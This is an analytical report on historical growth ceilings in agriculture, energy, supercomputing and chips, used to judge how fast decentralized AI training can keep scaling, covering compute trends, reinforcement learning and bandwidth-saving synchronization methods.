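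Corn yields kept rising after the switch to hybrids was complete. Sutch reports a later trial of 41 varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989, in which each year of breeding had added an average of 1.16 bushels per acre. Farmers also used more fertilizer and planted more densely. A forecaster who assumed that corn output would stop growing once hybrids had finished spreading would have been wrong. But the gains from breeding were roughly linear, so the percentage increase from them shrank each year.

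### Wind and solar power within countries and worldwide

The ceiling on wind and solar power is much less obvious than the ceiling on hybrid corn. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted growth curves country by country and identified those where growth had stabilized after initially accelerating. At their fastest, these countries typically added onshore wind power equal to 0.8 percent of their total electricity supply each year (the middle half ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 percent) and solar power equal to 0.6 percent (the middle half ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 percent).

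These figures are yearly additions, so if they stay constant, the growth rate falls. If a country adds solar power equal to 0.6 percent of its electricity supply each year, its solar power grows by 60 percent a year when solar provides 1 percent of supply, but by only 10 percent when solar provides 6 percent. The slowdown is large enough to matter for climate policy, because in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, wind adds more than 1.3 percent of electricity supply a year worldwide and solar adds more than 1.4 percent.

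Cherp and colleagues found that countries that started later generally moved through the stages of adoption faster but had not reached higher maximum growth, even though latecomers can buy mature equipment and copy what worked elsewhere. On a logistic curve, the largest yearly addition is rK/4, where r is the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. If r is higher in the late countries and rK/4 is not, then K must be lower. The latecomers would be approaching a lower ceiling more quickly, which is a much weaker form of catch-up than decentralized training needs.

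This evidence has two weaknesses. The analysis assumes that growth follows an S-curve, as Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* makes explicit, so the fitted curves cannot show that growth must eventually level off. And countries where growth is still accelerating have not yet reached their fastest growth. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Aleh Cherp himself says only that there may be natural limits to the speed of expansion.

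Worldwide, forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake of expecting too little growth. For many years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations leveling off almost at once, while the actual number kept rising. The agency presents these scenarios as the consequences of existing policies rather than as predictions, but many readers used them as forecasts. If yearly installations stay level, the growth rate of total capacity halves every time the total doubles. Growth in the world total did not slow nearly that much, because panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, and because new countries began to install them in large numbers as growth in the earlier ones leveled off.

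A world total can therefore keep growing quickly even when every mature market within it adds about the same amount each year. Decentralized training can't benefit in the same way, because Epoch AI's growth rate tracks the largest single run. Ten networks that stop growing at the same size do not produce a larger run unless they train one model together.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

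Solar forecasters had decades of data and still misjudged the slowdown. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is so easy to do. Rearranging the logistic law gives the headroom K/x in terms of the initial growth rate r and the present rate g:

K/x = 1 / (1 − g/r)

Suppose a forecaster knows the initial rate r exactly and measures the present rate g with a small error. The table gives the range of headroom the forecaster could infer, with the error expressed as a share of r.

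| Present size | True headroom | Estimate if the error is up to 5% | Estimate if the error is up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/100 | 100x | 17x to no ceiling at all | 9x to no ceiling at all |
| K/10 | 10x | 6.7x to 20x | 5x to no ceiling at all |
| K/2 | 2x | 1.8x to 2.2x | 1.7x to 2.5x |

The estimate becomes useful only when the system is well on its way to the ceiling, and by then the slowdown is already obvious. Real data on decentralized training are much worse than the table assumes. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of 3 even for well-documented runs. If the estimate for one of two runs a year apart is off by that much, true growth of 20x appears as either 7x or 60x, and the logarithmic growth rate is off by 37 percent.

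A growth ceiling can also move, and more precise measurements would not help with that. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) compared two logistic models of the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. The model that let the ceiling shift as the technology changed, and allowed farmers to give up the new varieties, fitted the data better than the one with a fixed ceiling. Similarly, the world now has more mobile subscriptions than people because many users have a second SIM card or device, although one phone per person once looked like a natural limit.

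Counting the inputs is usually more informative than extrapolating the growth curve. Supercomputer records make this possible because they include each machine's number of processors as well as its speed.

### Supercomputers and the end of growth in machine size

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has published a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that owners have submitted, ranked by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that speeds on the list grew 1.91x a year until 2008. After that, the speed of the last machine on the list grew only 1.55x a year. Over 11 years, speed increases roughly a thousandfold at the old rate and a hundredfold at the new one.

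The editors then looked for the cause by separating the number of processors in a machine from the speed of each one. They used new machines without special accelerator chips and counted sockets, the slots that each hold one processor. Until 2008, the number of sockets per machine grew 1.29x a year. Performance per socket grew 1.45x a year, and it continued to do so after 2008, while growth in the number of sockets fell to 1.07x. The products match the overall growth rates closely:

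1.29 × 1.45 = 1.87 before 2008

1.07 × 1.45 = 1.55 after 2008

Processors were improving as fast as before, but buyers had almost stopped adding more of them to each machine. A training network that has grown mainly by adding nodes faces the same risk. When it stops adding them, it can grow only as fast as its hardware improves, which is far slower than 20x a year and slower than the frontier's 5x.

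The reasons buyers stopped are less certain. Feldman (2017) wrote in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the slowdown had no definitive cause, but suspected electricity use. The largest power draw on the list had risen from about 2 megawatts to almost 18 in ten years. An owner whose building can't supply more power has to construct a larger one, wait for more efficient chips or rent computers elsewhere.

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, later emphasized the chips. The trade publication The Next Platform reported in June 2019 that he blamed the end of Dennard scaling, which had let manufacturers raise clock speeds without using more power as transistors shrank. It broke down between about 2005 and 2007. Manufacturers responded by putting more cores on each chip, but doubling the cores rarely makes a program run twice as fast. The two accounts are compatible, because chips could have kept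 improving on the benchmark while offering commercial buyers less for their money than they had come to expect, which could have led those buyers to choose smaller machines or keep their old ones.

The order in which growth slowed is strong evidence against a simple effect of size. If growth slowed because machines were getting too big, it should have slowed first for the biggest. Instead, growth in the speed of the last machine on the list slowed in 2008, while the combined speed of all 500, which depends mostly on the largest, kept its pace until 2013. Strohmaier's explanation is that the bottom of the list consists mainly of commercial machines, whose buyers care most about price. Government laboratories have stable budgets and could save for an extra year or two to afford a larger machine, until they could not wait any longer between purchases. Growth slowed for each group of buyers as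 it neared the limit of its own budget.

Strohmaier called the change "a real clean break", with steady exponential growth before and after it. That description held for about ten years. The later rows of the table below come from the speed of the last machine on the list. That speed was 165 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in 2015, 716 in June 2018 (Strohmaier, 2018, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*) and 1,320 in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020). By November 2026 it had reached 2,857 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*).

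| Period | Growth of the last machine on the list, per year |
|---|---|
| 1993 to 2008 | 1.91x |
| 2008 to 2015 | 1.55x |
| 2015 to June 2018 | about 1.6x |
| June 2018 to November 2020 | 1.29x |
| November 2020 to November 2026 | 1.14x |

Growth fell in steps, with long steady periods between them. During the second period, a forecaster who assumed that growth would not slow again would have done well for a decade and then badly. In 2015 the editors expected roughly hundredfold growth over the next decade or so, and warned that a slowdown in chip improvement would reduce it further. Their forecast was too optimistic for the bottom of the list. By June 2026, the last-ranked machine was only 16 times as fast as its 2015 counterpart, and the top-ranked machine was 65 times as fast (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026).

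In the most recent slowdown, TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new machines on its November list, the fewest ever, even though worldwide demand for computing hardware is at a record high. Most of the new chips go to AI data centers that never appear on the list. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the project itself attributes the slowdown to growth moving to those data centers rather than to technology slowing. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines has also held up better than growth at the bottom of the list, at about 1.4x a year since 2018. A measured growth rate can fall because growth has moved outside the population being measured, and a chart of that population will not show this.

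### Transistors and the rising cost of a constant rate

The density of transistors on computer chips is the best-known case of growth that did not slow. It has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from an American economics think tank, reports 25 doublings since 1970, an increase of more than 30 million times.

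But the constant rate required more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity, and finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate held steady, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was. An earlier version of the work put the decline at about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that pace, an 18-fold decline takes a little over 40 years.

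An 18-fold increase in effort over 25 doublings means that each tenfold increase in density made the next doubling about one and a half times as hard. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would therefore have dropped by about a third for each tenfold increase. This is the law of decay without a ceiling, with an exponent b of about 0.17. Density would then have risen only a few thousandfold over the same period, instead of 30-million-fold. This estimate uses only two endpoints and assumes a smooth relationship between them, but the gap between the two outcomes would still be very large even if the estimate were far off.

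The commentary from Equitable Growth argues that some readers were wrong to be surprised by these findings. The latest doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first did, so there was never much reason to think that the same number of people could achieve it. The commentary adds that exponential models are not the natural default just because they are easy to write down. This is a fair criticism of the economists' starting point, and it strengthens the case that growth depends on scale. On this view, constant growth is the exception and needs an explanation.

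Chip manufacturers could pay for larger research teams because denser chips found more uses and sales grew. Government laboratories bought supercomputers, but a faster machine did not increase their budgets. Decentralized training can also expand its research effort for some time, because its teams are small and could easily multiply. If its difficulty rose with scale as it did for transistors, growth of 20x a year would require research effort to grow about 1.7x a year. Nobody has measured whether difficulty rises this way, and small companies can sustain that pace only if larger models bring in more money from investors or customers.

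### Small firms and poor countries

Economists have argued for decades about whether small companies grow faster than large ones. Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931, says that a company's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Many later studies found that small companies grow faster, but how much of this is due to size is disputed. Small companies tend to be young, and young companies grow quickly if they survive. Small companies that shrink often close and disappear from the data, while large ones that shrink usually remain. A company may also be small only because it had a bad year, so its recovery looks like rapid growth.

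Similar problems affect the record of decentralized training. Teams publish the runs that work, and nobody would be calculating a growth rate if the early experiments had failed. This doesn't invalidate the 600,000-fold increase, but part of the gap between the field's growth rate and the frontier's may exist because the field is young and was selected for having grown. Neither factor helps much in predicting growth over the next six years.

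The debate about countries concerns catch-up growth more directly. In 1986 the American economist William Baumol reported that among 16 industrialized countries, those that were poorer in 1870 had grown faster since. Bradford De Long soon objected that these countries were in the sample because they had ended up rich, so any that started poor must have grown quickly. When he instead chose countries by how promising they looked in 1870, most of the pattern disappeared.

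Many economists then adopted a weaker claim, called conditional convergence, that a country grows faster the further it is below its own long-run income level. That level depends on the country's institutions, education and investment, and may be far below that of the richest countries. Since the 1990s, poorer countries have on average grown somewhat faster than rich ones even without adjusting for these differences, and researchers disagree about how long this will continue.

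Conditional convergence is probably the better model for a decentralized network. In the simple catch-up law, the network's growth rate depends on its distance from the frontier F, and the gap keeps narrowing. Under conditional convergence, if the network can attract only a thirtieth as much hardware as the leading company, its growth rate depends on its distance from F/30. It grows quickly at first, then slows to the frontier's rate while still 30 times smaller. The two models predict similar growth while the gap is a thousandfold.

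### Limits that held and limits that gave way

Growth lasted longest where the scarce input could expand, or where someone replaced it before it ran out. Hybrid corn in Iowa had to stop spreading once it covered the state's fixed corn acreage. Supercomputer buyers had limited budgets and power supplies, so the number of processors nearly stopped growing, although the processors kept improving. Solar manufacturers found new customers as their prices fell. Chipmakers replaced each manufacturing method as it reached its limits, and their sales could cover the rising cost.

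To sustain growth, a new method also has to provide more than one improvement. Graphics chips and other accelerators probably made up for some of the lost growth in supercomputers after 2008, but The Next Platform noted that such a change of architecture works only once. Decentralized training went through a comparable change when developers learned to synchronize every hundred steps instead of every step.

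Further changes of this kind would have to come quickly. If a method has room for one more tenfold increase, developers have only as long as that increase takes to replace it. Chip density took more than six years to grow tenfold, and supercomputer performance took about three and a half even before 2008. Decentralized training, at 20x a year, grows tenfold in nine months.

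## Fast growth from a small base inside AI

AI research offers closer comparisons than corn or supercomputers, because parts of it have also grown much faster than the frontier while they were small. Language models are the best-documented example.

### How language models caught up in 2020

In 2017 some of the largest training runs produced systems other than language models, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. That June, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and developers began to train much larger language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable language models had grown 9.5x a year since then, compared with 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable AI models of every kind. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, is widely used or has historical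 importance.

The largest language models, those that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, followed a different pattern. A single exponential fitted to the whole period gave growth of 10x a year, but a kinked exponential, which on a logarithmic chart is two straight lines with different slopes that meet at a break, fitted better. The fitting procedure chose the break date that gave the best fit with at least ten models on each side. It put the break in June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3, and growth after the break at 5.0x a year. The 90 percent interval for this rate is 3.1x to 7.3x, although a summary table in the same analysis labels it an 80 percent interval.

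A kinked curve always fits at least as closely as a straight line because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters; lower scores are better. The kinked curve scored 136 and the straight line 151. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and the kinked curve scored better in 98 percent of them. The date of the break is much less certain than its existence, with a 90 percent interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

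The size of the slowdown is uncertain too. A third curve, which includes a jump in compute at the break, scored about as well as the kinked line. In that fit, compute grew 6.7x a year after the break, and part of the catch-up was a sudden jump around the time of GPT-3. Among notable language models of all sizes, the straight line scored best overall, and the kinked line scored best in only 23 percent of resamples. This would be expected if only the largest models had run into a limit, but compute also varies so much across the wider group that a change of slope would be hard to detect.

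The growth rate before the break can be roughly estimated from the other two rates. Growing 10x a year for seven years multiplies compute by 10 million. The four years after the break, at 5x a year, account for a factor of only 625, which leaves a factor of 16,000 for the first three years, or about 25x a year. Language models therefore seem to have grown slightly faster in those three years than decentralized training has since 2020. At that rate, their gap with the frontier shrank about fivefold a year, so they would have started roughly a hundredfold behind it.

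Anyone who extended this early trend from GPT-3 would have expected GPT-4, less than three years later, to take more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10²⁵. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

After 2020, language models grew at about the same rate as the frontier. This is partly true by definition, because once language models make up most of the largest AI models, the two groups are nearly the same. But the shared rate could have been anywhere between 5x and 25x a year. It was close to 5x, which suggests that whatever had been limiting the largest runs now limited language models as well.

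The rate has held since 2024. In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still estimates that frontier language models have grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. If size alone had slowed language models in 2020, their growth should have kept slowing over those four orders of magnitude.

### The frontier's own slowdown around 2018

Growth at the frontier slowed too, even though no larger models were ahead of it. Epoch AI found a break around 2018 in the growth of the ten largest AI models of any kind, and a curve with a break fit the data better than a straight line in every resample. The estimated growth rate after the break depends on whether the curve is allowed to jump there and whether the data include AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games.

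| Data and curve | Break | Growth after the break | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AlphaGo, kink | January 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Without AlphaGo, jump allowed | August 2018 | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x |
| With AlphaGo, kink | January 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| With AlphaGo, jump allowed | June 2018 | 4.4x | 3.7x to 5.3x |

Epoch AI prefers the values in the first row because it considers the AlphaGo systems atypical of modern machine learning. Including them raises the trend just before the break, which exaggerates the slowdown.

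Epoch AI's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". Until 2018, experiments were small relative to the existing hardware, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account, and fitting a curve to the data cannot confirm it.

If the account is right, the limit was an amount of hardware, and 10²² FLOP was only what that hardware could deliver at the time. A single server with eight H100s, running at INTELLECT-1's efficiency, could now perform as many operations in about five weeks. For a decentralized network, the equivalent limit is the number of servers whose owners would join with little persuasion. If the parallel holds, growth would slow once the network had recruited those servers, then continue at a lower but fairly steady rate, as growth in frontier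 compute did after 2018.

### Reinforcement learning and its share of training

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent example. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions.

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had apparently used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its model o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Reinforcement learning still used relatively little compute. A colleague had estimated that it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Josh You argued that if reinforcement-learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it could reach the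 scale of total training compute within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of the total, about 4x a year.

Tenfold growth every three to five months is between 250x and 10,000x a year. At that rate, the compute used for reinforcement learning would grow from DeepSeek-R1's level to the frontier in 8 to 15 months, even if the frontier started at 10²⁶ FLOP and grew 4x a year. The limit on this growth is firmer than most, because reinforcement learning is part of training and cannot use more compute than the whole.

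Leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for each stage, so most of the evidence on what happened next is indirect. Estimates disagree even for DeepSeek, which is more open than most. You's article puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at about 20 percent of the cost of pretraining, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75 percent for the closely related R1-Zero.

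The clearest sign that reinforcement learning had caught up came within two months of the forecast. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Discussing the chart that November in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same point but were probably close.

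xAI's chart is weak evidence because it comes from a product launch, and it may overstate how many operations went to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning runs chips at 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. If the chart shows chip time, reinforcement learning accounted for less than half of the operations.

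Reports from 2026 suggest that the shift continued. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the leading developers were focused on expanding reinforcement learning and credited it with major gains in capability. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that reinforcement learning had become most of the work of Scale AI, which supplies training data, though this measures demand for data rather than compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the model it started from. The article claims that the same is now true of frontier developers, but one company's smaller model cannot establish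 that.

Simple arithmetic is better evidence that the early growth rate has ended. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning compute then grew tenfold every five months, the slow end of You's range, a run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by November 2026. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and at 40 percent of its rated speed it would take about 20 years to finish such a run. Even if reinforcement learning took only a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, the run would still occupy the whole data center for about two years.

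You was therefore almost certainly right that growth would slow, but it is unknown whether it settled at 4x a year or stayed somewhat higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to smaller training runs and found that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. If developers follow that rule, compute for reinforcement learning will keep growing faster than total training compute, though the gap between the two growth rates must shrink as reinforcement learning's share nears 100 percent.

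Developers also seem to have returned to improving pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's published measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and have improved since GPT-5.3. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning stopped being the more efficient way to improve a model. Another is that OpenAI was waiting for new data centers, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives as a reason for the lull in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that Ord suspects the pattern is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

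### AI chips after the surge of 2023

The supply of AI chips grew fastest just after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also be uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

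A long-run average can hide a slowdown like this. An earlier Epoch AI estimate gave a single growth rate for total AI computing capacity of 3.3x a year since 2022. One year of 6x growth followed by three years of 2.5x growth would average 3.1x a year. Total capacity lags new sales, so the two series are not directly comparable, but extrapolating the average would predict faster growth than recent sales support.

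Another overhang may explain the surge. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mainly for video games, and could switch factories from other products to AI chips. Growth has to slow once most of the suitable capacity has switched. The essay's claim that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 looks too high, because at 3.3x a year it would have grown about 180-fold by May 2026, when the essay appeared.

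Growth at the frontier could run into the same limit. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world total, which they can do because much of that total still belongs to others. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes. Decentralized projects would then be trying to catch up with a frontier that grows more slowly, but they would also have to compete with these companies for the remaining chips.

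### Evidence against a general slowdown

Frontier compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since about 2018, which is evidence against expecting every fast-growing part of AI to slow. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train Google DeepMind's largest models grew 4.9x a year between 2012 and May 2024, and that the figure for OpenAI was 5.3x between 2017 and May 2024 (with a wide interval of 2.5x to 10.2x), so turnover among companies is not the main reason for the growth. It came mostly from investors' willingness to pay more each year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5x a year and that the computing power one dollar buys has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, which together give 5.2x.

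Progress in AI capabilities has even sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, on which GPT-4 gets 126 and INTELLECT-1 gets 100. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, which it links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning model five months after that date, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

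Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted later models. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. The best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration, but its record before reasoning models covered only about a year. The other three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

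This is evidence against the view that progress must slow as its level rises. But the speed-up may be growth from a small base. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improved models cheaply only because developers had spent so little on it. In his example, when reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. By his estimate, developers have increased reinforcement learning a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and a second millionfold increase would multiply that cost about a million times.

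Reinforcement learning also gives poor returns, on Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts. Letting a model compute 100 times as much while answering raised its score in a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same gain would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, likewise thinks the acceleration probably comes from extra computation while answering, which models learn to use through reinforcement learning. But he expects further improvement, because some models now benefit from more computation per task than they ever used in training.

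Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the cost, and methods have probably improved since. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute.

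The index had not slowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI reports that the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and another 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second period began after xAI's chart had suggested that reinforcement learning was no longer small. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow at other companies, or better methods and renewed pretraining compensated for its slowdown. In the second case, overall progress could stay steady even as each method slowed in turn.

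### Why these developers could grow so quickly

Language models, reinforcement learning and AI chips all drew on resources that others had built for different purposes. Each grew very fast until it was using a large share of those resources. Decentralized training may be at the same early stage, since most independently owned chips have never been used in a training run.

Unlike a decentralized project, the companies behind the earlier growth already controlled much of what they needed. OpenAI could give reinforcement learning ten times as much compute by reassigning its own machines. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for less than half of the compute developers use for research, so a company could shift a lot of compute to a promising method without expanding its data centers. Managers could make that decision in a day. A decentralized project has to persuade each machine's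 owner separately, and making its largest run ten times bigger takes about ten times the machine time, rather than adding 9 percent to a larger budget.

Language models and reinforcement learning show that a method can grow much faster than the frontier until it gets close to it. But they are favorable precedents, because their developers had access to frontier hardware throughout. Like Baumol's sixteen rich countries, both methods also attract attention because they succeeded. A closer precedent would be a group that started with a few machines and reached the frontier by borrowing more from thousands of owners.

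## Communication and synchronization as a distributed run grows

A group that borrows machines from thousands of owners has to connect them over the internet, which carries data far more slowly than the cables in a data center. Developers can reduce the amount of data the machines send in several ways, and the drawbacks of each change differently with scale. The growth rate falls only if these drawbacks increase more steeply as runs get larger.

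### Data parallelism

The simplest way to share training among many machines is data parallelism, in which every node holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, every node takes its own part of a batch of text and calculates how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. This list of numbers, one per parameter, is called the gradient. The nodes average their gradients and apply the same change, so their copies stay identical.

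The gradient has one value for each parameter, and the nodes have to exchange it at every step. Epoch AI calculates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending the gradient and receiving the average would take about 8 days. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 steps in its training run would take about 5,000 years. Synchronizing in under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

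Adding nodes doesn't have to increase how much data each one sends. In a ring all-reduce, the nodes form a circle and pass partial sums around it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a decentralized training system from Pluralis, puts each node's traffic at about twice the size of the gradient. This amount is nearly the same for ten nodes as for ten thousand, though it grows in proportion to the model's size.

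The number of consecutive messages grows with the size of the ring, at about two per node. If each message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, these delays alone add up to over half an hour in a ring of 10,000 nodes. Arranging the nodes as a tree largely solves this, because the delay then grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

Slow nodes are a separate problem. A synchronized step ends only when the last node has finished. Suppose each node has a 1 percent chance of being delayed in any step. Delays then affect about 10 percent of steps with 10 nodes, 63 percent with 100 nodes, and nearly all steps with 1,000 nodes. Beyond that, adding nodes barely changes how often the network waits, but it makes very long waits more likely.

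### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo reduces traffic by letting each node train alone for many steps between exchanges, as INTELLECT-1 did. The nodes then average their changes and treat the average as one step of a second, slower training process, whose own learning rate sets how far to move. This outer process also has momentum, so each step carries over part of the direction of earlier ones.

Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth this saves for a 10-billion-parameter model that takes 0.8 seconds per step. The table gives the connection speed needed between sites, in gigabits per second.

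| Synchronization | To spend 50% of the time computing | To spend 95% of the time computing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (conventional) | 105 | 222 |
| Every 100 steps | 1.4 | 23 |
| Every 300 steps | 0.5 | 9 |

The saving is much smaller if a developer wants to keep the chips busy nearly all the time. Even synchronizing every 300 steps then requires far faster connections than most homes have.

The interval cannot keep growing, because the copies drift apart while they train alone, and an average of very different models is less useful. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Their method did worst when it synchronized at every step, but among intervals longer than one step, longer ones raised the loss. The increase was smaller for larger models, which suggests that large runs can synchronize less often. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors used intervals of up to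 500 steps with only a small reduction in quality.

Very long intervals also leave a run with few opportunities to combine its nodes' work. At 45 minutes per round, INTELLECT-1's 42 days allowed for about 1,300 synchronizations. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 would have left about 160, and synchronizing every 10,000 steps would have left 16. Going from every step to every hundred steps cut traffic a hundredfold, but developers probably cannot get another hundredfold reduction by lengthening the interval again.

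### Compressing the updates

Nodes can also send fewer bits for each parameter. Quantization does this by rounding the numbers. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per parameter instead of 32, and some later methods send 4. Researchers have also tried a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that this is unproven at scale. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and usually keeps the largest. To reduce the resulting error, each node can store whatever it did not send and add it to its next update, so that a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

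*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) combined these methods in the largest decentralized pretraining run so far, training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a compression of 146x.

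Better encoding would shrink the updates only a little further. Positions take up 12 of every 14 bits, and the theoretical minimum is about 7.4 bits per position, so a perfect encoding would shrink the updates by a factor of only 1.5. Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to that minimum took too much processing. Further compression would mostly have to come from sending fewer than one change in 64, and the changes left out would then be more out of date when they arrived.

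The run spent most of its time computing. In a typical round with 20 nodes, each a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the nodes trained for 20 minutes and synchronized for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size, was about 82 percent. These measured times are more informative than the paper's assumed upload speed of at most 110 megabits per second, at which an update of about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes.

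Covenant-72B also synchronized more often than INTELLECT-1, every 30 steps instead of every 100. It sent 37 times fewer bits per parameter in each synchronization, but only 11 times fewer per training step. More frequent synchronization therefore offset part of the reduction from better compression, but it tends to produce a better model.

This kind of compression gets less effective as nodes are added. In Covenant-72B, each node downloaded the updates of all the other nodes selected for that round, so downloads grew in proportion to the number of nodes. With more than about 73 nodes, each would have received more data than in a ring exchanging complete 8-bit updates. Covenant-72B never reached that point because it used at most 20 nodes' updates per round. A server could add the updates together first, but different nodes choose different parameters, so the sum of many sparse updates covers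 most parameters.

### Communicating while computing

Nodes can also send data while they train. Streaming DiLoCo does this by dividing the parameters into groups and synchronizing one group at a time. Epoch AI reports that this method, combined with infrequent synchronization and 4-bit updates, reduces the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with plain data parallelism.

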